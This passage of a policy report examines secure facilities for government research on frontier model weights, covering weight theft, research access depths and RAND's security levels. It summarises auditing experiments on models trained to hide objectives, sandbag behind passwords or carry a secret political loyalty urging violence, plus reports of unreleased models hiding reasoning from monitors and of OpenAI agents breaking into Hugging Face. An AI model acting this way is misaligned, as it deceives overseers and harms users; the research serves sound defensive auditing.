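# Secure facilities for government research on frontier model weights

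## Model weights, research access and secure facilities

A secure facility for research on frontier model weights is a guarded site where scientists can study the inner workings of the most capable AI models, but nobody can take the models away. The idea combines AI safety research and government security, which developed separately. AI safety researchers try to find out whether a model has dangerous abilities or pursues aims its makers did not intend. Government security officers have spent decades keeping secrets within secure rooms, networks and small groups of vetted people. A frontier model, meaning a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time, usually belongs to a private company such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, and outsiders can use it only over the internet. That access is enough for most purposes, but some safety research requires access to the file that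 contains the model itself.

### The file

A model's weights are the enormous set of numbers that training adjusts until the model gives good answers. In a study of how to protect weights, the research organisation RAND (2024) uses the word for every parameter that a model learns in training, and treats them as the result of a developer's spending on data, computing and better algorithms.

A model with a trillion parameters takes up one terabyte if each parameter is stored in one byte, and two terabytes if each is stored in two. Either version fits on a portable drive smaller than a paperback. Sending one terabyte over a network takes a little over two hours at one gigabit per second and about three months at one megabit per second. RAND considers the size an advantage for defenders because a transfer that large is easier to notice or block.

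Model weights are worth stealing because they let a thief run the model while avoiding nearly all the cost of making it. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Besides the weights, a thief needs only the computing power to run the model, which RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a piece of a word), and the architecture, which is the structure the weights fit into. A thief might be able to work out the architecture from the weights. These are 2024 prices for 2024 models.

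Most of the developer's safeguards run on its own servers, so they no longer apply once someone copies the weights elsewhere. On a public service, programs called classifiers screen prompts and answers, and the company keeps logs and can close an abuser's account. Refusals that the model learned in training do travel with the weights, but the new holder can train them out. Nor can anyone recall a copy, because the holder can make more copies and the developer cannot shut down a model on a machine it does not control. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) makes the same point about weights that a company publishes on purpose, which it can no longer control after release. By RAND's count, at least one of the most capable models of its time, and arguably two, had already leaked irreversibly by 2024.

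Weights are easier to defend not only because of their size but also because they are a discrete file that a company can keep on a few guarded servers. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), contrasts them with the know-how behind them, which sits in code, chat messages and people's heads. Most uses of a model never require anyone to read the weights directly, so a company can put an interface that resists copying in front of them. Research on the model's internals is an exception because it can require direct access.

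### How deep a researcher can look

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, sort outside access into three depths.

With black-box access, a researcher sends the model inputs and reads its outputs. The developer can widen this access, for example by showing the model's written reasoning (its "chain of thought"), switching off the classifiers, or supplying a "helpful-only" version that was never trained to refuse. But no one can try every input, and black-box methods have proved unreliable at finding backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only in response to a particular trigger.

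Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's internals. The researcher might see the probability the model gave each possible next token, or some of its activations, which are the intermediate numbers it computes while processing an input. Charnock and colleagues also classify fine-tuning, which is further training on examples the researcher chooses, as grey-box access.

White-box access lets the researcher read and change all the activations, see the gradients (which show how an output would shift if each weight shifted), and fine-tune the model toward any goal that a formula can express. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) uses a broader definition, which also includes access to the architecture, the training data and the weights themselves, with permission to alter the weights. The report comes from a taskforce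 at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank, and Google supported it.

Three kinds of safety work call for access at this end of the scale. Interpretability research requires a model's activations because it looks for internal patterns that correspond to concepts, such as a pattern that appears when the model states something false. Elicitation by fine-tuning tests whether a model has an ability that it does not show when asked. If a little extra training brings out skill at designing a pathogen, for example, the model probably had that skill already. Researchers measuring raw capability want the safeguards removed, since a refusal can look just like an inability.

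Not all three require a copy of the weights. Researchers can learn much about a model's raw capability by querying a helpful-only version through an ordinary interface, and a developer can offer fine-tuning as a service. Charnock and colleagues point out that even white-box tools can work through a programming interface while the parameters stay on the developer's servers. Researchers who rely on such a service have less freedom to choose their methods. Hurel and colleagues repeat a complaint by Benjamin Bucknall and Robert Trager, two governance researchers, that there is little clarity about which functions the service ought to provide. Researchers who hold the weights don't have to settle that in advance. Experiments on auditing models with and without the weights have begun to measure how much the deeper access improves results.

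Deeper access also increases the risk of theft, even when no files are shared. Token probabilities can reveal a model's size and parts of its design. Activations and gradients reveal more, and Charnock and colleagues cite work suggesting that a determined evaluator could use them to recover internal parameters or, at the extreme, weights. Developers therefore limit access, but there is no agreed rule for how much is enough. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without defining it. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from June 2026, predicts that the pressure will grow because evaluators will need more access as models become more sophisticated.

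### Air gaps, classified networks, SCIFs and clearances

An air gap is the absence of any wired or wireless connection between a computer system and the outside world. Data then crosses only on removable media that a person carries by hand, according to TechTarget's *air gap (air gapping)*. This stops an attacker who works over the internet, but it does less to stop the person carrying the drive, because a terabyte fits in a pocket, as shown above.

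A classified network is a set of linked computers that a government has approved for classified information up to a stated level and keeps separate from the public internet. It can join buildings in many cities, so an intruder who gets in at one site may be able to reach others. A single air-gapped room does not have this weakness because it has no network connection to other sites.

A SCIF, or sensitive compartmented information facility, is a room or building for the most closely held US intelligence. ODNI's *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2010) is a directive, known as ICD 705, from the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies. It allows people to process, store, use or discuss such material only in an accredited SCIF. The head of an intelligence agency, or a delegate, accredits each one against uniform physical and technical requirements and can waive some of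 them for a documented need. Accreditation covers the premises but does not provide the racks of specialised chips that a frontier model runs on, or the power and cooling for them.

The Congressional Research Service's *Security Clearance Process* (2023) defines a security clearance as a determination that a person is eligible for access to classified information, and adds that a clearance alone does not grant that access. The holder must also need the particular information for their work.

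### Commercial secrets and classified information

Governments built these secure facilities for classified information, and model weights are not normally classified. The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) sets out what US officials may classify. The US government must own the information, control it, or have had it produced. The information must also fall into a listed category, such as weapons systems or scientific matters relating to national security. An official with the proper authority must make the decision and be able to describe the damage that disclosure threatens. The level is Confidential for "damage", Secret for "serious damage" and Top Secret for "exceptionally grave damage".

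A model that a company trains with its own money for its own customers generally fails that last condition, however much harm a thief could do with it. The weights are a trade secret. A government laboratory could still store them on a classified system and guard them as strictly as anything else there, but the developer would be relying on a contract and trade-secret law rather than the rules that protect classified material. Those rules also do not address the developer's concern about what a rival company might learn.

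If laboratory staff fine-tuned a model on classified documents, the altered weights would probably count as classified, and the company that developed the model might be unable to take back the improved version. The US government can also restrict a model without classifying it. RUSI recounts that in June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to order Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two of its models, including access by Anthropic's own foreign employees. Similar rules would shrink a research site's pool of potential staff before anyone applied for a clearance.

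### Three places to keep the weights

A government that wants this kind of research has three broad arrangements to choose from.

A government can hold a copy of the weights itself. The developer delivers the file to a national laboratory or an agency, which runs the model on its own machines. Researchers can then try any method and take as long as they like. The extra time matters. Charnock and colleagues note that two outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had less than a week with it, while the EU code treats 20 working days as the minimum for most evaluations. However, the developer has to trust people it did not hire and systems it may not be allowed to inspect.

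A contractor can hold the copy instead, in a data centre that the government has accredited. Cloud companies already work with agencies on classified computing. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA, 2026), which looks after the US nuclear arsenal, announced in June that it had set up a cloud for secret nuclear information with Amazon Web Services. The government then doesn't have to build its own computing centre, but a third organisation's staff may be able to access the copy.

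The weights can also stay with the developer while researchers access them in person or over a controlled link. This report calls that arrangement a developer-hosted enclave. Charnock and colleagues list precautions that other industries use for such visits: escorts, personnel screening, accounts that expire, and logs of every action. This arrangement avoids creating a new copy of the weights, but it makes the researchers less independent, because the company decides which version of the model they see and which tools they get, and can watch what they look for.

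The number of copies of a model's weights matters because a thief needs only one. RAND advises developers to keep all copies on a small number of monitored systems and to reduce the number of people with access. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer has a 5 per cent chance of losing its weights in a given year, that a government site holding a second copy has a 1 per cent chance, and that the two risks are independent. The chance that at least one copy is stolen is then 5.95 per cent, less than one percentage point more than the developer's risk alone. If the two figures were swapped, the government copy would raise the risk nearly sixfold, from 1 per cent to 5.95 per cent. How much a second copy adds to the risk therefore depends on how the government site's security compares with the developer's, which RAND grades on a five-level scale.

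A government site could plausibly be more secure than a developer's. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, writing about know-how, judge that companies might need government help with some measures at the highest levels of protection, such as shielded facilities and staff vetting to government standards. But a government could provide that help without moving the weights, by vetting the staff of a developer's own enclave and sharing its building standards.

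### Models that outsiders never see

The choice has become more pressing in late 2026 because the strongest models are now unreleased. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published by the news site Axios on 24 November, Mills (2026) reported that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than anything they sell. More than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates described models that were difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in tests. Staff at both companies are arguing over whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and some want training to stop.

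The sources are anonymous and many have a stake in the argument, but the companies did not dispute the main point in the replies Mills reports. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". One public sign of what the unreleased models can do is that a mathematician at Anthropic used a research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unproven for more than 150 years.

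Such a model has no public service through which outside researchers could study it. Black-box testing may also reveal less about it than about its predecessors. According to Mills's sources, the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning, or write a cover story that satisfies the people monitoring them. If that is right, reading a model's activations becomes more valuable, because its output is a less reliable check.

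The government tests some models before their public release. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported new agreements in May under which Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI let the Commerce Department test powerful models. An executive order in June added a voluntary government preview of certain models before release. The administration has not published the framework for this preview, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists which models it covers among the unknowns. If a planned release triggers the preview, the government might never preview a model that its developer decides not to release.

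## Auditing experiments with and without access to the weights

Much of the research on auditing AI models builds on a blind experiment at Anthropic. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues gave a model a secret goal and challenged four teams to discover it. The goal was reward hacking, which means earning high marks from whatever system scores a model's answers, whether or not the answers are good. The researchers taught the model this goal with synthetic documents that described the behaviour instead of demonstrating it, then trained the model not to admit to it. Three of the four teams found the goal (Sheshadri, Ewart et al., *AuditBench*, 2026).

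*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) relates the outcome to access. A team with the weights and the training data uncovered the goal, while the team that could only query the model through an interface did not. The successful team may have been able to find the answer without the weights, because it could search the training documents, which described the behaviour. A single failure is also weak evidence, since teams differ in skill and luck. The game included no harmless decoys, so it could not show how often the same methods would raise a false alarm.

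A later experiment suggests how much the training data can help auditors who don't have the weights. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, fine-tuned three sizes of Qwen-2.5, a model whose weights anyone can download, to be secretly loyal to one politician. When a user held extreme views and acting on them would help the politician, the fine-tuned models urged the user to act, even if that meant violence. They did so in about 70 per cent of the conversations designed to trigger this behaviour and in no more than 2.5 per cent of similar ones. On ordinary requests they behaved almost exactly like the original Qwen.

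Lamerton and Roger tested five techniques for auditors who could only query the model, such as asking direct questions and writing the first words of the model's answer for it. None of them detected the loyalty, even when the auditor knew what kind of user would trigger it. The techniques sometimes worked once the auditor knew the politician's name, but the best result was 17 per cent of attempts. The researchers also took random batches of 100 training conversations and had another AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rate how worrying each conversation was. This picked out planted examples even where they made up about 3 per cent of the data, though it became less precise as the share fell.

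Lamerton and Roger did not try tools that read activations, so their experiment doesn't show how well an auditor with the weights would have done. It does matter for the design of a secure facility, because a laboratory that received the weights without the training data would lack the only thing that reliably revealed the loyalty. A laboratory with neither could still ask the developer to let it search the data, and Charnock and colleagues list controlled queries of training datasets among the things a developer could offer.

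### Models that hide what they can do

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government body that tests frontier models, ran a stricter game that included harmless models. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a red team built five models, and a blue team had to work out which of them were sandbagging, or scoring below their real ability on a test.

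Two of the five models were built to underperform. Cedar was a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama that imitated a much weaker Llama unless its prompt opened with a secret password. Oak underperformed only on hacking puzzles that required software tools, and its password was a two-space indent in the list of tools instead of the usual four. The red team gave two of the three harmless models odd habits to draw suspicion, and made the third, Yew, by padding a small Llama with layers that do nothing.

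The blue team held the weights of all five models from the start, and only the rules on using them changed. In the first phase it had 160 person-hours, a working week for four people, to read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes. A probe is a small classifier that learns to recognise a pattern in a model's activations, in this case the pattern that goes with dishonest statements. In the second phase the team had another 80 person-hours and could also fine-tune the models on up to sixteen correct solutions from a stronger model. These are the probabilities of sandbagging that it gave:

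| Model | What the red team had built | Without fine-tuning | With fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbags on most tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbags on hacking puzzles only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless, overuses double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless, switches languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless, small model padded to look large | 95% | 95% |

By the rules of the game the blue team got one model right in the first phase and two in the second, which is worse than tossing a coin. (The rules also rewarded extreme figures, which probably pushed the percentages up.)

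In the first phase, the team concluded that only Cedar was fit to deploy. It had relied mostly on prompts, which raised the scores of harmless models as much as those of sandbaggers, sometimes when the prompt had nothing to do with the test. It also distrusted Yew, although Yew was in effect the same as the trusted model the team had for comparison. The probes did better, giving high readings for Cedar on many tests. But they also responded to Baobab's double negatives, and the team did not trust them enough to change its verdict.

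Fine-tuning exposed Cedar, which scored higher after training on a single correct solution than it did with the password. Taylor and colleagues later found that the same training would have raised Oak's score on the hacking puzzles by about 35 percentage points, but the blue team had run out of time before it could set up training for tasks with tools. Fine-tuning also gave false alarms. It raised Baobab's score on a hard science test by 10 points, so the team continued to suspect that model.

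Fine-tuning was therefore much better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. Removal may be enough for a government that wants to know the worst a model could do, because the evaluator needs the true score and does not need to know why the earlier one was low.

The result comes from an experiment with only one blue team, and Taylor and colleagues warn that a model that sandbagged for its own ends might be harder to correct than one with a password. For open-ended work such as research, there may be no correct solution to train on.

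### What activations add

In a November 2026 experiment, Goyal and colleagues measured the value of access, data and computing power. They trained detectors to tell lies from honest replies in transcripts from four open-weight language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. They tested every combination of how much of the model a detector had access to, how many transcripts it was trained on and how large the detector was. They scored each detector by the probability that it would rank a random lie above a random honest reply, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

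A detector trained on 3,000 transcripts without activations scored 0.90 on average. One trained on only 100 transcripts scored 0.92 when it was also given activations from the single layer closest to the output. With that layer and 3,000 transcripts, the score rose to 0.98. Each deeper layer added 0.01 or less on average, which suggests that a developer could provide most of the benefit by sharing a small part of the model's internals.

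These figures apply to the kind of lie the detectors were trained on, in which the model had instructions to deceive. On other kinds of lie, the average score of the best-equipped detectors fell from 0.99 to 0.67. One test used lies in which a model under pressure changed its usual answer. On that test, the detectors did no better than guessing on two of the models, and access to activations made the results slightly worse. Goyal and colleagues suspect that the detectors had learned to recognise the instruction to lie.

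Activations also helped less when the auditor did not know what to look for. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. An AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 then questioned each model and submitted ten guesses. With ordinary chat access it found the behaviour in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best tool raised that to 58 per cent and did not use the model's internals. With this tool, another AI model wrote varied opening passages, and the audited model continued them as plain text, outside the usual chat format.

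Tools that read or altered activations raised the auditing agent's success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the easiest models to audit, but lowered it by three to four percentage points on the models with the toughest training against confession. The agent was partly at fault. When the hidden behaviour was cheating on programming tests, a tool that labels patterns in the activations pointed to competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking generic questions about coding. A more capable agent, or a person, might have used the clue better.

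The two experiments' results are consistent if activations are most useful to an auditor who already has examples of what they are looking for. Goyal and colleagues trained their detectors on replies labelled as honest or as lies, while Sheshadri and colleagues' agent had to guess what was wrong. An auditor of a new frontier model is closer to the agent's position.

### The case against black-box audits

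These results bear on the argument in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) that querying a model can reveal faults but cannot rule them out. At the time, as far as the public knew, outside auditors of the leading proprietary models had mostly black-box access.

Casper and colleagues gave the example of an auditor who wants to know whether a model panders to its users' politics. Sample answers would prove little. If a classifier could not tell from the model's activations whether the user was conservative or liberal, the auditor would have better grounds to believe that the model treats both alike. Casper and colleagues added that gradients help auditors build stronger attacks, that fine-tuning can bring out dormant abilities, and that training data and internal documents help auditors decide what to test.

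The evidence is strongest for the claim about fine-tuning, the method that exposed Cedar. Lamerton and Roger's experiment supports both the warning about hidden triggers and the case for access to training data. The evidence for interpretability is more mixed. In the example about politics, the assurance is only as reliable as the classifier, and a better classifier might find what the first one missed. The detectors failed on unfamiliar lies, which shows that this problem occurs in practice.

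Cen and Alur (2024) put more weight on black-box access in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, and consider it the minimum for an informative audit. Black-box access shows how the system would actually behave, and the same test works on any model. For some questions, it is also nearly sufficient. Goyal and colleagues estimated how differently small classifiers treated two groups of people. With a reasonably large detector, more queries cut the error by 0.04 to 0.10, while access to internals cut it by 0.03 at most. This is unsurprising because unequal treatment is a property of the outputs.

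### Open-weight models as a substitute

The language models in all of these later experiments (Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma) have public weights. Researchers can already download weights to study, which is a serious objection to building a secure facility.

The research group Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months since January. On its index of general capability, the gap was 8 points, about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. For cyber capabilities, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months as of October 2026, with GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, as the leading open-weight model. Epoch AI also reported that a GLM-5.3 model had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, at roughly $1,000 each. Models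 that anyone can download are therefore capable enough that their dangers are worth studying. The gap to the unreleased models that Axios described in November is presumably wider.

Open-weight models may even be better than frontier models for research on general methods. To test whether an auditing technique works, researchers need a model with a known fault, and the simplest way to get one is to plant the fault themselves. They can then publish the model so that others can repeat the test, as both UK AISI and Sheshadri and colleagues did, but no developer would allow this with its frontier weights.

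Research on open-weight models cannot establish whether a particular frontier model is safe. A hidden loyalty comes from a model's own training, so studying Qwen cannot reveal whether a Claude or GPT model has one. Measurements from one model are also a poor guide to another. Goyal and colleagues' detectors scored 0.78 on Mistral and 0.91 on Gemma when given only the text of replies. UK AISI's blue team was misled when it tried to calibrate its prompts on a trusted model, because different harmless models responded to different prompts.

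Some tools also have to be rebuilt for each model. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks activations down into features a person can label, and it generally works only on the model it was trained for. UK AISI's blue team did not use them because training one for each model would have taken too long. Researchers can therefore develop a method on open weights, but they need the frontier model's activations to apply it to that model. It is also unclear whether methods tested on 70-billion-parameter models still work on much more capable ones.

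The short lag also limits what a thief would gain. If anyone can download an equally capable model within four to seven months, a stolen copy is worth most before then. Some research on frontier weights also loses value as open-weight models catch up. A study that takes a year to finish may describe abilities that open-weight models have had for months, although its findings about that particular model would still matter to anyone who uses it.

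### What requires the file itself

Casper and colleagues described "de facto white-box" access, in which auditors can run any process they like on a model but cannot copy its parameters. The methods that helped in the experiments are possible with this kind of access. A developer could let outsiders read the model's activations, fine-tune it and have it continue raw text, either on the developer's servers or in a secure room on the developer's premises. Auditors could first develop their tests on a mock model that they control completely, such as an open-weight model.

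Such an interface is hard to design. Casper and colleagues note that sharing a small subset of the weights would probably do little harm, but that the products of weights and activations might let someone reconstruct the parameters. The developer therefore needs to be able to refuse individual requests, and the auditor needs a way to appeal. Refusals and appeals could slow exploratory work, which depends on trial and error. Sheshadri and colleagues had to redesign their tools for reading activations several times before an agent could get anything usable from them.

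Another advantage of holding the weights is knowing which model produced the results. Goyal and colleagues simulated a dishonest developer who answers an auditor's query with the model's response to a different input. A detector that saw only the final answers could do no better than chance, and full access to internals raised its average score to only about 0.7. The models were tiny classifiers, so these figures are weak evidence about language models, but anyone who works through a developer's interface faces the same problem. A laboratory that runs the weights itself avoids it, provided that the developer delivered the right file.

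A copy also lets researchers repeat an experiment after the developer has replaced the model, which Charnock and colleagues consider important for independent checks. It frees them from the developer's timetable and terms too. In 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Goyal and colleagues, the only outside investigation consisted of three researchers who spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They had to keep to seven agreed questions and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report. A copy of the weights would have let them query the model freely, but so would a contract or law requiring OpenAI to give them access to it.

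## RAND's five security levels and what developers require

Before a developer sends a copy of its weights to another site, it needs a way to compare that site's security with its own. The usual measure is the five-level scale in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a May 2024 RAND report by Sella Nevo and five co-authors. They interviewed 32 people, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies and six government information security specialists, about how someone might steal a model and who could do it.

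### The attacks and the attackers

RAND used the interviews and a search of past break-ins to list 38 "attack vectors", or methods that bring a thief closer to the weights, and grouped them into nine categories. Four cover ordinary hacking: running unauthorised code on a machine, stealing or guessing passwords, breaking the access control system, and bypassing it. The other five are attacks specific to AI (such as training an imitation on a model's answers), eavesdropping and similar ways into protected networks, physical entry, tampering through suppliers, and recruiting or blackmailing people.

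RAND's list of attack methods ranges from a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a computer to armed break-ins and military takeover. RAND found that attackers had already used the great majority of these methods in the real world. It included a few others because experts thought they were likely to appear soon or vouched for cases that had never become public.

Twelve of the 38 methods involve physical entry or recruiting people, and governments have decades of practice at stopping both. But the list also includes crossing an air gap and stealing from an additional, less secure copy. A government laboratory would hold such a copy if it guarded the weights less well than the developer does.

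RAND then sorted attackers into five classes by "operational capacity", meaning the resources and skill behind an operation. Each class has a matching security level, the security a system needs to stop attackers in that class.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Independent layers of security |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers making untargeted attacks | Not specified |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Not specified |
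| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, well-resourced terrorists, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | 2 |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies, which can run more than 100 a year | 4 |
| SL5 | The handful of operations to which the most capable states give top priority | 8 |

The classes describe operations, so one intelligence agency can appear in both the SL4 row, for its routine work, and the SL5 row, for its most urgent project. Whether SL4 is enough for a research site therefore depends on how badly a foreign state wants the models inside. A building known to hold several companies' best models would be an unusually attractive target.

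### What the upper levels require

SL1 and SL2 consist mostly of ordinary good practices, such as encryption, guarded data centres and regular software updates. Each higher level includes all the measures from the levels below it and adds more.

At SL3, developers have to assume the attacker may already be inside. RAND advises them to manage all the weights centrally on dedicated machines, and to let authorised staff use them only through a software interface that makes copying difficult. More than one person must approve sensitive access. Developers also monitor how staff use the weights and pay an elite outside team to attempt a break-in.

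Some of the experts insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. RAND suggests that the restrictive interface can ease the problem, although research on a model's internals may still need more direct access.

At SL4 the attacker is a state, and RAND no longer trusts software or general-purpose hardware at the critical points. The developer isolates the storage system and installs hardware that limits how fast data can leave. It also uses confidential computing, which keeps the weights encrypted except inside a protected part of the chip and can prove which code is running there. The experts agreed overwhelmingly that confidential computing was the right next step, although it was not ready for production use in mid-2024. They disagreed about the output limits, which some called incredibly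 useful and others thought ineffective and harmful to legitimate work.

A limit of one megabit per second would make stealing the weights take months, but it would also slow research on a model's internals, because activations are bulky too. Suppose a model has 100 layers and a researcher records 10,000 activations from each, at two bytes per activation. Each token then yields two megabytes, which take 16 seconds to send, so the activations for a 500-word page would take about three hours. Researchers at such a site would have to analyse activations inside the protected area and take out only their results.

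SL5 requires the operator to keep the weights on a completely isolated network, except when the model is serving users. Guards or colleagues supervise everyone who enters. The operator disables most means of communication in the hardware. It buys software and equipment only from extremely reliable suppliers or makes its own. Even people with approved access should be unable to carry large amounts of data out of the room. The operator has to put security ahead of keeping the system running. For example, if a critical fault appears on the isolated network, engineers are not allowed to plug in an outside device to diagnose it.

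RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and that implementing all of its measures would probably require help from the national security community. It did not say that SL4 would require such help, but it expected both levels to reduce a company's productivity considerably. A detailed draft standard for SL5 now exists.

Much of the difficulty of reaching SL5 came from serving customers. RAND did not think off-the-shelf products could defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state, and it called for more research on how to serve users at SL5. A laboratory that only does research has no customers, so it can disconnect from the internet. It would still need chips and software it could trust, and enough supervised staff to run them.

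### How RAND arrived at the levels

The levels rest on expert judgement, not on tests of systems built to each standard. RAND asked experts to score, from 1 to 5, how feasible each attack method was for each class of attacker, assuming a single operation against an average technology company with SL1 security. It then placed most defences at the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 for the relevant method, and adjusted the result in further rounds of consultation. Most experts commented on only a minority of the methods, and some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers, so the scores are not true averages. RAND describes them as a conceptual "center of mass" of opinion.

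Records of past thefts would have been a poor substitute, because an estimate based on them would understate what states can do. Skilled and persistent groups usually operate for years before anyone discovers them, and many national security experts told RAND that the public never hears of most of the best-resourced state attacks.

The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed most about SL4 and SL5, where a facility for frontier weights would most need agreement. Their opinions ranged from the view that SL3 would stop every attacker to the view that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state.

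RAND also doesn't give a failure rate for any level. It expects an SL4 system to "likely thwart most" standard state operations, but doesn't quantify "likely" or "most". Suppose a site stops 95 per cent of them. If ten states each tried once and the outcomes were independent, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 40 per cent. The levels are therefore more useful for comparing two sites than for predicting whether either will lose its weights.

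The scores have also aged. RAND treats large stocks of zero-days, which are software flaws unknown to the maker, as something that sets states apart from other attackers. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026), the company's Astra model can find such flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. A criminal group with a similar model could attack in ways RAND expected mainly from states, and a site built to the 2024 SL3 list might no longer stop the attackers SL3 is meant to stop. Defenders can use the same models to find and fix the flaws first, so it is hard to say whether attackers or defenders gain more.

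### Anthropic

Anthropic grades its safeguards on its own scale, called AI Safety Levels (ASLs), and the numbers do not correspond to RAND's. In the current version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. In March 2025, it described the security part of ASL-3 as "highly protected against non-state attackers" who try to steal weights.

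Two months later Anthropic narrowed that aim to exclude sophisticated insiders and insiders compromised by a state. It reasoned that a catastrophe with chemical or biological weapons would most likely require many people to have an unguarded model, and that this was more likely to happen through a jailbreak (a way of prompting a model past its safeguards) than through theft. It added that few employees would be able to steal the weights. RAND says SL3 should stop insider threats and makes no exception for sophisticated ones, so a company could meet ASL-3 without meeting SL3.

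Anthropic's reasoning is weaker for a copy in a government laboratory. The laboratory would give a new group of people access, and foreign intelligence services already try to recruit people in such places. The reasoning also concerns particular capabilities that worried Anthropic in 2025. A single thief could do great harm with a model that can break into well-protected systems.

The 2026 policy includes SL4 as a recommendation for the whole industry. Anthropic thinks security roughly in line with SL4 will probably be necessary once models can replace the rare specialists who could design new biological or chemical weapons, or once they can automate AI research. In the case of automated research, it also thinks even insiders with the highest access, up to the chief executive, should be unable to use the model to cause a catastrophe. The company's own plans for that stage are less definite,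 but they include "moonshot" security research projects and logs of all critical development work, which AI systems check for suspicious behaviour.

This is a change from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which the company described as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Anthropic now argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a review by the AI governance research centre GovAI, gives a RAND security level as an example of the measures affected. But if Anthropic has strong evidence that all its competitors have contained the risk of catastrophe, it promises to delay its most capable models until it can match their safeguards. It makes a similar promise for when it has a clear lead.

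### Google and OpenAI

Google uses RAND's scale more directly and starts from a lower level. The April 2026 version of its framework introduced a Security Level 2+ standard for models that could be misused. A newsletter post on the update, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, describes this as SL2 plus measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state actors. Those attackers are what separate SL3 from SL2, so the strength of the standard depends almost entirely on what the extra measures are.

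Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also allows the company to go ahead with a model that has not reached the recommended security level if it judges the existing security adequate, for example because it matches or exceeds what protects other models with similar capabilities. Google can also do so if it thinks the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks. Like Anthropic, Google argues that some safeguards achieve much less for society unless the whole industry adopts them. Both companies' commitments could therefore become stronger if a law or an agreement bound their rivals too.

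OpenAI's public commitments are less specific about which attackers they are meant to stop. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) describes a security programme aligned with ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security, and supported by outside assessments. The programme protects unreleased weights with encryption, continuous monitoring, detailed logs and a rule that more than one person must approve access. These are sensible controls, and several appear in RAND's lists, but the versions needed to stop criminals are very different from those needed to stop intelligence agencies.

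OpenAI's separate *Preparedness Framework* sets stricter terms for the most dangerous models. It requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches a "Critical" threshold, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. Astra was the first model to receive that designation, because of its cyber capabilities. A critic had asked OpenAI, in a blog post about the framework's previous revision titled *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, to state which attackers it planned to withstand and to adopt at least the goal of being able to reach SL5. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company began another rewrite in August 2026. OpenAI does not appear to have published the result by early December.

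### The EU's code of practice

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets a comparable goal but doesn't cite a RAND level. Each company that signs must specify which attackers its security should stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders. That list is close to the one for SL3, which was the minimum in the code's third draft. In the final version, companies define the goal themselves but must consider what their models can do.

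OpenAI uses its governance framework as the public summary of the fuller document that the code requires. The fuller document should therefore identify the attackers, even though the summary focuses more on controls. A government that wanted to host OpenAI's weights could ask to see the fuller document.

### The level companies have reached

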